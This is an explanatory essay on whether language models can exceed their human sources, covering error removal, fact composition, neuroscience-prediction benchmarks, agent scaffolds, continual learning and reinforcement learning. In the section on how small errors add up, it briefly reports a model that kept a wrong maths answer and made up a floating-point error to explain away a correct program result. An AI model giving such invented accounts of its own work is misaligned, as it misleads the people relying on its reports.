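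Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some success. A model can memorise every two-step answer, or it can learn one table of single facts and use it twice. The second method is simpler once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed amount for the step that combines them. They assume that training favours simpler solutions. But their experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 single facts, so by this argument the result should have been better than 34%, unless the fixed amount is large.

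Later work helps explain the gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a model often identified the middle item correctly, here the screenwriter, but its later layers then failed to use it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compares methods for adding new facts to a model. With several standard methods, the model answered 36–45% of two-step questions when its later layers recognised the new middle item, and 14–24% when they mostly didn't. A method designed to make the item recognisable reached 71%. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) attributes poor results in a related test mainly to a lack of variety in the training data. If these explanations are right, better training could fix much of the problem.

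A simpler remedy is to let the model write down the intermediate answer. When Abreu and colleagues had their model name the screenwriter before giving the award, it answered over 60% of the questions. They point out that this turns generalization into selection, since each step is a question that some expert could answer. A model that reasons in writing can therefore reach new conclusions by combining steps that its individual sources might have taken.

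### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

One of Yudkowsky's examples was that a model has to predict a results section without having seen the results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this called BrainBench. Each item pairs an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 with an altered version that has the same background and methods but different results. The altered version might change "decreases" to "increases", for example, or swap the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the real abstract, so guessing would score 50%.

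The researchers made 200 such pairs and gave them to 171 neuroscience experts, most of them doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. They also measured how well each language model predicted the text of each version, and counted the better-predicted version as the model's choice. The experts averaged 63.4% correct and the models 81.4%. Counting only answers from people whose self-rated expertise on that question was in the top 20% raised the human score to 66.2%. Every model beat the human average, including some with 7 billion parameters.

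The models probably hadn't memorised the abstracts. They did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model that the team trained from scratch on text without the test papers also beat the experts. The models also didn't rely only on odd wording in the altered sentences, since they did much worse when given those sentences without the rest of the abstract. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers improved one model by 3%.

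This is good evidence that a model trained on human writing can beat individual experts at something scientists care about. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models combine many weak, noisy signals from across a literature too large for anyone to read. That would involve both denoising and generalization. However, a vote among several experts might have closed some of the gap.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained small models on neuroscience papers with the text reversed. A 124-million-parameter model matched the experts on BrainBench, and a 774-million-parameter model beat them. A model trained on reversed text is unlikely to be following an author's reasoning step by step. In Christiano's terms, at least this kind of prediction doesn't seem to work by imitating human thought.

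Picking the right result from two options is easier than coming up with it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, but others require a number or a description of the result. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The experts also knew which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of their stated confidence.

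The two studies aren't directly comparable. On BrainBench, a model's confidence did track its accuracy. But Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models how confident they were. The questions also came from different sciences. Still, the large lead on BrainBench doesn't seem to carry over to open questions about experiments, at least for models like GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

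### Fewer mistakes or new ideas

How far a model can surpass its sources depends on the method. Removing scattered errors can only get it to the answer most of its sources lean towards. This helps a lot where people know what to do but often make mistakes, but not where they share a misconception. Selection can make the model as good as the best available expert on each question, though it still wouldn't know more law than the best lawyer. Cotton-Barratt expects progress to slow down near this level.

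Combining knowledge has no such obvious limit, because people have combined only a small share of the facts they have written down. A commenter under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* gave the example of Darwin, who saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly deduced that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. Another commenter pointed out that you couldn't deduce the properties of an undiscovered species of bacteria this way. That information isn't in any existing text, so someone has to study the bacteria directly.

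Lowering the temperature removes insights as well as blunders, because both are rare. Suppose 99 out of 100 experts give the standard answer to a question and one gives a better answer that the others haven't thought of. A model that imitates them gives the better answer 1% of the time. At temperature 0.5, that falls to about 1 time in 10,000, and near zero it almost never happens. If none of the experts has had the idea, a vote among their answers can't produce it.

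Low temperature also makes ordinary text less varied. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) measured variety in one model's training text and in its output by dividing the number of different two-token sequences by the total number of two-token sequences. The result was 0.71 for the training text, 0.56 for the model at temperature 1, and 0.28 when the model always chose the most probable token.

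Zhang and colleagues write that their results are evidence that a model can make fewer errors, but not that it can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. Abreu and colleagues likewise say their framework leaves out what they call "skill discovery". There is some evidence that networks can go further in simple settings. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that small models trained on symbolic puzzles can work out rules that their training examples left out, but claims only that this is possible in principle for language models.

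A model might also produce a new idea by chance, or by combining old ones in an unusual way. It would then need to tell the good idea from the many bad ones that are just as rare in human writing. It couldn't do this by looking at how often people express each idea, but it could sometimes use a proof checker or an experiment.

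## What would turn a language model into a human-level agent?

Running an experiment, or working on a proof until a checker accepts it, takes many steps. Someone has to choose what to try, remember how it went and notice when to give up. A person using a chatbot does most of this themselves. They have a goal, write a prompt, judge the answer and try again if it isn't good enough. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd proposed that software take over the person's part.

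### Herd's design

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking, called System 1, from slow, deliberate thinking, called System 2. Herd thought GPT-4's System 1 was already better than a person's, but that it had little or no System 2. His design uses the model for quick first answers and adds a System 2.

Much of what Herd adds to the language model is executive function, the ability to direct your own thinking, for example by splitting a goal into smaller ones or noticing that a plan has failed. A scaffold can do some of this with extra prompts. AutoGPT, an agent people experimented with in 2023, prompted the model to divide a user's goal into subgoals and, after each action, to judge whether it had worked. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, so Herd suggested another prompt to check whether the recent past seemed repetitive.

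The agent also needs episodic memory, or memory for particular events. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. AutoGPT saved records of its earlier steps, searched them for passages close in meaning to its current situation, and added those passages to the window. Herd expected memory and executive function to help each other. Suppose an agent fails to buy a hairbrush. If a prompt first establishes that the agent had trouble placing the order, the search can retrieve earlier orders from similar websites. If the prompt establishes instead that the agent couldn't find a hairbrush, the search can retrieve cases where a shop used another name for one.

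Herd also wanted the agent to be able to stop and think. A person facing a rickety bridge may pause to imagine what could go wrong, recall similar bridges and look for another way across. A model that answers at once does none of this, even when much depends on the answer. Herd sketched a rule that scores an option by its expected reward, its risk and the time pressure. If the score is too low, the agent makes another prediction, then moves on to a different option, and eventually looks for a plan that avoids the decision. He admitted this sounds "insanely arbitrary" but thought people make complex decisions in much the same way.

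In his 2025 comment on *A Bear Case*, Herd matched these parts to regions of the brain. He likened the language model to the posterior cortex, the rear part of the brain's outer layer. The prefrontal cortex keeps a person on task, the hippocampus and nearby cortex store an event after a single experience, and the basal ganglia help people choose something better than the first thing that comes to mind. He thought RL had already largely supplied executive function for problems with checkable answers.

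The comparison suggests what to add to a language model, but it doesn't show that adding it will work. A patient who recovered their memory could use it at once because the rest of their brain can already use memories, but a language model given a memory might not be able to use it as well. A critic on LessWrong called it a mistake to assume that something like feedback would help a language model as much as it would help a person. Human brain regions also exchange far richer signals than short passages of text. Herd acknowledged that text files were substantially more limited than human memory, though he thought they might work well enough in practice.

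*Thoughts on LLM Agents* criticizes agents that look like "every diagram from a cognitive science paper", with a few very general components such as a long-term memory and a central executive. It calls these designs "very underconstrained". If a component is just labelled "memory", the programmer still has to decide what to save and when to look it up. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates* (2026), developers nonetheless often build agents this way, adding goals, planning, memory and tools to a language model, and have to make detailed choices about how to build each component.

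### A three-day job

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent first plans to study the old records, write a conversion program, test it and switch over. It then reads some of the records, finds that staff wrote dates with the day first until 2015 and the month first afterwards, and saves a note about this.

By the second day, the finding is no longer in the context window because so much text has followed it. When the agent starts writing the conversion program, it retrieves the note and makes the program handle both formats. To check the result, it counts the customers in each database and finds 312 missing from the new one. Those customers have no postcode, which the new database requires, so the agent revises its plan and asks the firm what to do about them. On the third day, the counts match, and the last item on the agent's list is to delete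 the old records. Nobody could undo that, so the agent asks for permission first.

The job goes wrong in a different way for each missing component. Without a plan, the agent does whatever the latest text suggests, and may write the conversion program before looking at any records. Without the note, or if it never retrieves the note, it may assume that there is only one date format and turn 3 April into 4 March. Without the count, nobody learns about the 312 missing customers until one of them complains. An agent that checks its work but can't revise its plan will run the same program again and lose the same customers. An agent that never stops to think may delete the old records while they are the only complete copy.

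### How small errors add up

An agent may take hundreds of steps over three days. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the job, its chance of getting through 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Checking can improve this a lot. Suppose a step fails with probability $e$, a check catches a fraction $c$ of the failures, and the agent repeats the step until the check passes. Of all attempts, a share $1-e$ are right and a share $e(1-c)$ are wrong but pass anyway. The probability that the agent moves on with a correct result is therefore

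$$q = \frac{1-e}{(1-e) + e(1-c)} = \frac{1-e}{1-ec}$$

With $e = 0.01$, the chance of finishing the whole job is:

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A check that catches 90% of errors lets the agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Repeating steps adds few calls to the model, because only about one step in a hundred needs it, but checking every step could double the number of calls.

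The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Real errors often don't meet these assumptions. If the agent has misread the firm's instructions, the work based on that misreading will look right to it, and the same model will probably repeat the mistake when asked to check. An outside check, such as the customer count, is more useful, provided the agent accepts the result. In the 2025 discussion with Herd, one commenter described a model that got a maths problem wrong and then ran a program that gave the right answer. The model repeated its wrong answer and attributed the difference to a floating-point error that it had made up. Herd replied that agents would need to ask themselves how sure they are of important facts and how they could check them, as people learn to do.

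All this takes more computing than a single answer. In 2023, Herd guessed that an agent with these improvements might need about ten times as many model calls as ordinary prompting. In 2025, he estimated that running one all day would cost $20 to $30, or about $7,000 to $11,000 a year if it ran every day. He based this partly on OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription, which its chief executive had said didn't quite cover the average subscriber's use. Even at ten times Herd's estimate, the agent would have cost no more than many American professionals earn. Models and prices have changed since, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

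### A scaffold can run any program

Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the right scaffold could turn a language model into any AI program that someone can write down. A computer program is a long series of very simple operations. If a model can reliably carry out a single operation, a scaffold can store the program and its data and have the model perform each operation in turn. In principle, a model that plays chess badly could beat the world champion by working through a chess program this way. The base model's own skill therefore puts no absolute limit on what the agent can do.

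Cotton-Barratt called this "wildly impractical" and meant it only as a thought experiment. The skill at chess would come from whoever wrote the chess program, and an ordinary processor would run that program far faster and with fewer mistakes. Nobody has a program for being a good lawyer, which is why people want a language model. The practical question is how much agents improve as people put more work into scaffolds, and Cotton-Barratt left it to be settled empirically. He also raised the possibility that each model has a potential that a good scaffold can bring out but can't exceed.

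### Ruthenis's objection

By 2025, Ruthenis thought it was clear that scaffolding would not make language models autonomous. He wrote in *A Bear Case* that developers had built increasingly contrived scaffolds for almost no improvement. If language models had even the beginnings of real autonomy, he argued, the simplest AutoGPT setup would have brought it out in early 2023.

Ruthenis's explanation was that a model can solve problems whose solutions are in its training text, and problems very close to them, but not much else. This is why a model can be excellent at one task and fail at another that would be easy for any person who could do the first. A long project gradually moves away from familiar problems. A large piece of software, for example, acquires its own names, rules and exceptions, until no memorised pattern fits it well. For Ruthenis, real agency means continuing to pursue the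 goal even at that point. He thought newer models lasted longer before failing only because they had memorised more patterns.

AutoGPT's early failures are weak evidence that language models lack general ability, because we would expect the same failures from models with plenty of ability but almost no usable memory. Herd's genius who can't form new memories would have failed in the same setup.

Ruthenis also wrote that agents seemed as bad at staying on target as they had been in the days of GPT-3.5. But by early 2026, people on both sides of the argument about learning assumed that models could do software tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. His earlier point that the tasks used to test models are cleaner than real work would still be a partial answer. He also admitted to nagging doubts, and said that if AI solved mathematics, that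 might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

### Learning on the job

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) is more specific about what is missing. Steven Byrnes, who also wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that models can do the eight-hour tasks but denies that they learn anything in the process. Their training text includes so much code that a person would need a century to read it, day and night. He thinks someone who had read it all could complete an eight-hour task just by combining things they already knew.

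People also keep learning after they start a job, which a language model normally can't do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. After the freeze, the model's weights (the internal numbers that hold what it has learned) no longer change. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, but it loses this when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls this a computational form of anterograde amnesia, the condition Herd gave his genius.

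Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, says that when he writes an essay with a model, its first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites them and tells it why. After about four paragraphs the suggestions become good, but nothing the model learned about his style carries over to the next session. A human assistant would remember what they had learned and would hardly need correcting after a few months.

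Learning on the job also requires sample efficiency, because a workplace offers few examples to learn from. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* calls the methods for training AI crude compared with the way a child develops, though it grants that their scale partly makes up for this. Cotton-Barratt didn't think the inefficiency mattered much, since developers can feed a model far more text than anyone could read. That is a good answer for subjects with a huge literature, such as contract law, but one firm's way of handling late invoices may appear in only three emails.

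The gap in data efficiency between language models and people may shrink. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person encounters, and the models reached about GPT-2's level of linguistic competence. Some people concluded that models use data inefficiently mainly because developers have had plenty of it. A sceptic replied that no one has yet trained a model as capable as GPT-4 on so little text.

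### Can notes replace learning?

Byrnes argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating someone who has it. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, starting from random play and improving over a million steps. A second model learns to imitate the whole record, including the improvement. Byrnes thinks this imitator would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves and end up playing better than anything it had seen. The first program improved by repeatedly changing its weights. The imitator's weights are frozen after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out.

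Readers offered counterexamples from papers in which one agent had imitated another agent's learning history. Byrnes proposed the stricter test of cutting off the record before the teacher has finished improving and seeing whether the imitator improves anyway. One reader thought a graph in one of the papers showed this, but later agreed they had misread it. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Training used only 50 steps at a time, yet the network kept learning correctly up to step 100. The network did imitate a learner, but the rule mostly requires keeping track of the number of tries and the payouts for each machine, which is much easier than learning Breakout.

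A model that can write as it works is a harder case for Byrnes. To address it, he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A model passes text through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one before, so it can take only a limited number of these steps for each token. It then starts on the next token with the same weights, and the textbooks are as unintelligible as before. A student would be slow too, but after a few weeks her brain would have changed and the sentences would begin to make sense.

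One commenter disagreed that the model would have to start again on each pass. Once it had worked out that a matrix is a way of transforming vectors, it could write this down in whatever words it could most easily use. On the next pass, its early layers could read the conclusion and its later layers could build on it. RL might teach it to write good notes. Byrnes replied that the notes would just be more textbook material. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors, in a single pass, to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra.

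Nobody has run this experiment. Both sides accept that the number of layers limits how far a model can reason per token, but they disagree about how much of a new idea it can put into words and recover later. Abreu and colleagues found that a model did much better on a two-step question when it wrote down the intermediate answer, which slightly favours the commenter. But that model had already learned the separate facts in training, so it didn't have to understand anything new.

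The commenter conceded that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but doubted that a model would need to learn so deeply to do AI research. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and these may be enough for many easy improvements to AI. If that is right, an agent that fails Byrnes's test could still do much of the work of designing its successors.

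### Memory and learning in 2026

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that the field largely treats continual learning as context management, which means controlling what text the model has in front of it. For instance, an agent keeps files of notes, and when its context window fills up, it writes a summary and continues from that. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models use their notes better. Its evidence is informal. Claude ignored an irrelevant note, while Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, always brought it up.

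Summaries also lose information. Patel reported in 2025 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He doubted that notes would work well outside programming, and compared relying on them to teaching someone the saxophone by giving them a written account of what you had learned. Better models will probably write better summaries, but this won't help much with skills that people can't put into words.

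Other researchers are trying to change the model's weights. Developers can already do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new text, but it takes time. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network trained to predict the result of fine-tuning. It can turn a document into a small set of extra weights almost at once. Byrnes thought the idea was cool but didn't count it as real continual learning. It does seem closer to memorising a document than to working out new ideas.

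Developers can also use lessons from one model to train the next. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that ChatGPT, considered as a single product over several years, has learned a good deal from experience, because people complained about its mistakes and OpenAI changed later versions. Another suggested that agents could learn through their context windows for a few months, and developers would then train a new model on the results that worked. This is slower than an employee who can use a new lesson the next day, but every copy of the new model benefits.

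Experts disagree about how long a better solution to continual learning will take. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Outsiders were left guessing whether the company had unpublished results. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expected true AGI in the next decade or two. He rejected the idea that firms outside programming were simply slow to adopt AI. Borrowing a point from Byrnes, he noted that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away, so if AI doesn't, it probably lacks some of their abilities. One commenter had long argued that learning within the context window would never be enough, but admitted that this view had made their predictions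 worse. They now leaned towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, would be enough.

If developers solve the problem, they will have the human-level agent Herd described, but his case for a slow takeoff will be weaker. People surpass their teachers by learning from their own work, and an agent that could do this would no longer depend on human text. Herd still expected years of gradual progress, but the pace would depend partly on how well the agent could tell good work from bad. That is much harder to do for a business plan than for a program with tests.

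## Can reinforcement learning take a model beyond human examples?

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a way to check the model's own attempts, not a written answer to imitate. For example, developers can train a model to factor 3127 without knowing the factors. The model outputs 53 and 59, a program multiplies them, and the reward is 1 if the product is 3127 and 0 otherwise.

Most checks still rely on some human work, since someone has usually already solved the maths problem or written the tests for the software. But an answer key specifies only the right result, so the model can reach it by a method the key's author never thought of.

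The model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it. If the task were to factor a number whose factors are hundreds of digits long, every attempt would fail, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. The difficult cases for RL are those where good answers are possible but rare.

### Learning Go from the rules alone

Board games provide the best precedent for surpassing people with RL. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and from practice against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game, it played a move that its own model of human play gave a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. A model that only imitated people, sampled at low temperature, would almost never have played that move. AlphaGo could play it because it also estimated which moves led to wins.

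A year later, AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. It started with only the rules and played random moves at first. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) the same way and beat the strongest existing programs at both.

These programs show that a learner can surpass people without any human examples, but Go suits RL unusually well. The rules always determine the winner, and a computer can play millions of games. Because the program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even a random player gets useful feedback from the start. A language model working on a hard maths problem has no equally weak opponent and may fail every time. Picking tokens at random would also practically never produce a proof, so developers start from a base model trained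 on human text. That text therefore still determines which answers the model is likely to try first.

### How RL trains a language model

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a base model and its RL-trained version working on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. Factoring the left side gives one set of 67 pairs and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) is in both sets, so the answer is 117. The base model misses this overlap, while the RL-trained version checks for it.

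Most of the experiments described below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for answering 117 and 0 for anything else.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average to get the attempt's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the model to make every token in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely.
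5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, write out the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

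Suppose one of eight attempts reaches the correct answer, 117. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, seven times the size of the roughly −0.38 that each wrong attempt gets. The model is then more likely to write what it wrote in the correct attempt, including the step where it checked for an overlap.

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is true even if seven of the wrong attempts gave 118 and the only mistake in each was not subtracting the shared pair.

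GRPO doesn't isolate the steps that made an attempt succeed, so it also reinforces useless ones. But a useless step will probably appear about as often in failed attempts at the same problem, where GRPO discourages it, so the effects roughly cancel out over many groups. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate its own successes, including their useless steps.

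### Does RL add ability or make it reliable?

If RL can reinforce only what the model already does now and then, perhaps it doesn't add any ability. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will usually fail if it gets one try, but its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%.

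| Success per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 2% | 28% | 99% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 50%, pass@1 rises sharply while pass@256 barely changes. A large rise in pass@256 across a set of problems would suggest that the model can now solve some that it could almost never solve before.

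Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the models they started from overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

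Lucky guesses could inflate these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked. They also found that base models gave a fairly high probability to the solutions their RL-trained versions wrote. They concluded that RL had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce and had not taught them new ones.

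In the same study, a model that imitated the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did surpass its base model at every $k$. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through large-scale RL, so some of what the smaller model copied may have come from RL, and the result doesn't clearly favor imitation over RL.

### Why base models catch up

The 2026 results mostly confirm the pattern, though even two or more years of AIME problems make a small test. Zhang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 AIME problems. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%.

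To find where the gain came from, they also generated text with the base model, substituting the RL-trained model's token only where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered 35%.

Changing a few tokens can have a large effect, just as a grandmaster who overruled a club player on two moves per game would win most of the games. Each token borrowed from the RL-trained model affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the base model's answers became nearly twice as long. RL also did more than lower the temperature, since Zhang and colleagues got no consistent gain on AIME when they sharpened the base model's probabilities over whole answers. The 4% of tokens were also hard to replace with a simple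 rule. The RL-trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score to 4.5%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 is weak evidence about whether a model has learned anything new. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. Further training on the problem can barely raise that score, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model may lose rare solutions to other problems. During most of one training run, from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

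During that training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. A few of the gains may be luck, since a base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail 256 times in a row. The researchers' other experiment is better evidence. They trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, using a reward of −1 to push the model away from its wrong answers. This avoided GRPO's zero advantage and raised pass@256 above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks.

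Their full method, which concentrates training on such problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 rose by at most 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues give a good reason not to treat falling pass@256 as proof that RL teaches nothing, but their gains are small.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach before the model tries the right one. The paper proposes a remedy that protects solutions the base model already has, but does not claim that the remedy finds new ones.

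### Problems the base model never solves

Others report that RL can go further. Researchers on a 2025 project called ProRL trained a model with RL for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model learned to solve letter puzzles on which its base model did poorly. Because ProRL used a large mixture of problems, it is hard to tell what caused the improvement.

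Sun and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, an old computer game about factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for its puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass/fail rewards didn't help, because when every attempt fails, all of them get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

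The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After about 100 training steps, the model's programs were better but still almost never passed every test. The researchers switched back to pass/fail rewards, and for about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

This is hard to describe as making an existing ability reliable. The model might still have solved a puzzle if given 100,000 attempts, but nobody could have used that ability in practice. The partial credit was essential, though, and it is easy to give in programming.

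Mathematics problems usually don't offer partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) returned to the AIME problem with the answer 117. A 7-billion-parameter model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before RL and 10.2% after training with pass/fail rewards. When another language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five key steps, the success rate rose to 92.2%. But the steps came from a known solution, and the researchers trained and tested the model on the same problem. The experiment shows that good partial credit can help a lot, but not how to provide it for a problem nobody has solved.

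To control what the base model knew, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small one from scratch on made-up rules for shortening strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". To shorten "bae", the base model would write "bc" and then "a". The researchers limited how much the model could write, so it couldn't finish the harder problems one rule at a time. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on only easier problems, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a".

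They found something similar with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logical circuits. They tested it on four levels of problems that were too long to solve step by step, with 40 problems at each level. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, with 16 attempts at each problem. Before RL, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never required, and applied it correctly to 7 of 9 circuits.

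Abdulsalam and colleagues make a strong case that RL can build new procedures out of familiar steps. But the base models failed because of the length limit, and might have solved many of the problems with a higher one. Human experts learn in a similar way, since a mathematician who has proved a lemma can use it later without repeating the proof. Learning to combine familiar steps is a real improvement, but it is far from coming up with a new idea in mathematics.

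*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, RL needs a base model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability. This fits the experiments. When the model too rarely produces complete solutions, RL needs partial credit, easier starting problems, or some other way to make complete solutions more likely.

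The distinction between ability and reliability also matters less on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. At 90% per step, it would succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts, and its pass@256 would be below 1%. If RL takes a model from 90% to 99%, the model can complete tasks it almost never completed before, even though it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains many of the apparently new abilities from RL this way.

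That is probably the best way to reconcile most of these results, but nearly all of them come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many from one family. Clay and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that a Qwen maths model can improve even with random rewards when it is trained on a narrow set of maths prompts. Random rewards carry no information about the right answers, so they can only strengthen what the model already tended to do. Small gains on Qwen models therefore don't prove much about learning from rewards.

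### How much does more RL buy?

RL could add ability but require too much compute to add very much. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, examined this in October 2025 using OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models. On AIME, letting a model write 100 times as many tokens before answering typically raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing its RL training 100 times raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. From the difference in slope, Ord estimated that ten times the RL training improves scores about as much as letting the model use three times the tokens to answer. OpenAI's later models roughly fitted this estimate, since o3 could match o1 with about a third of the tokens.

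Early gains from RL were cheap because companies had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as the original training on text, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Grok 4 appears to have reached that point by July 2025, based on a chart from its developer, xAI. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL, which no company could afford. He expected more of the gains to come from letting models think longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

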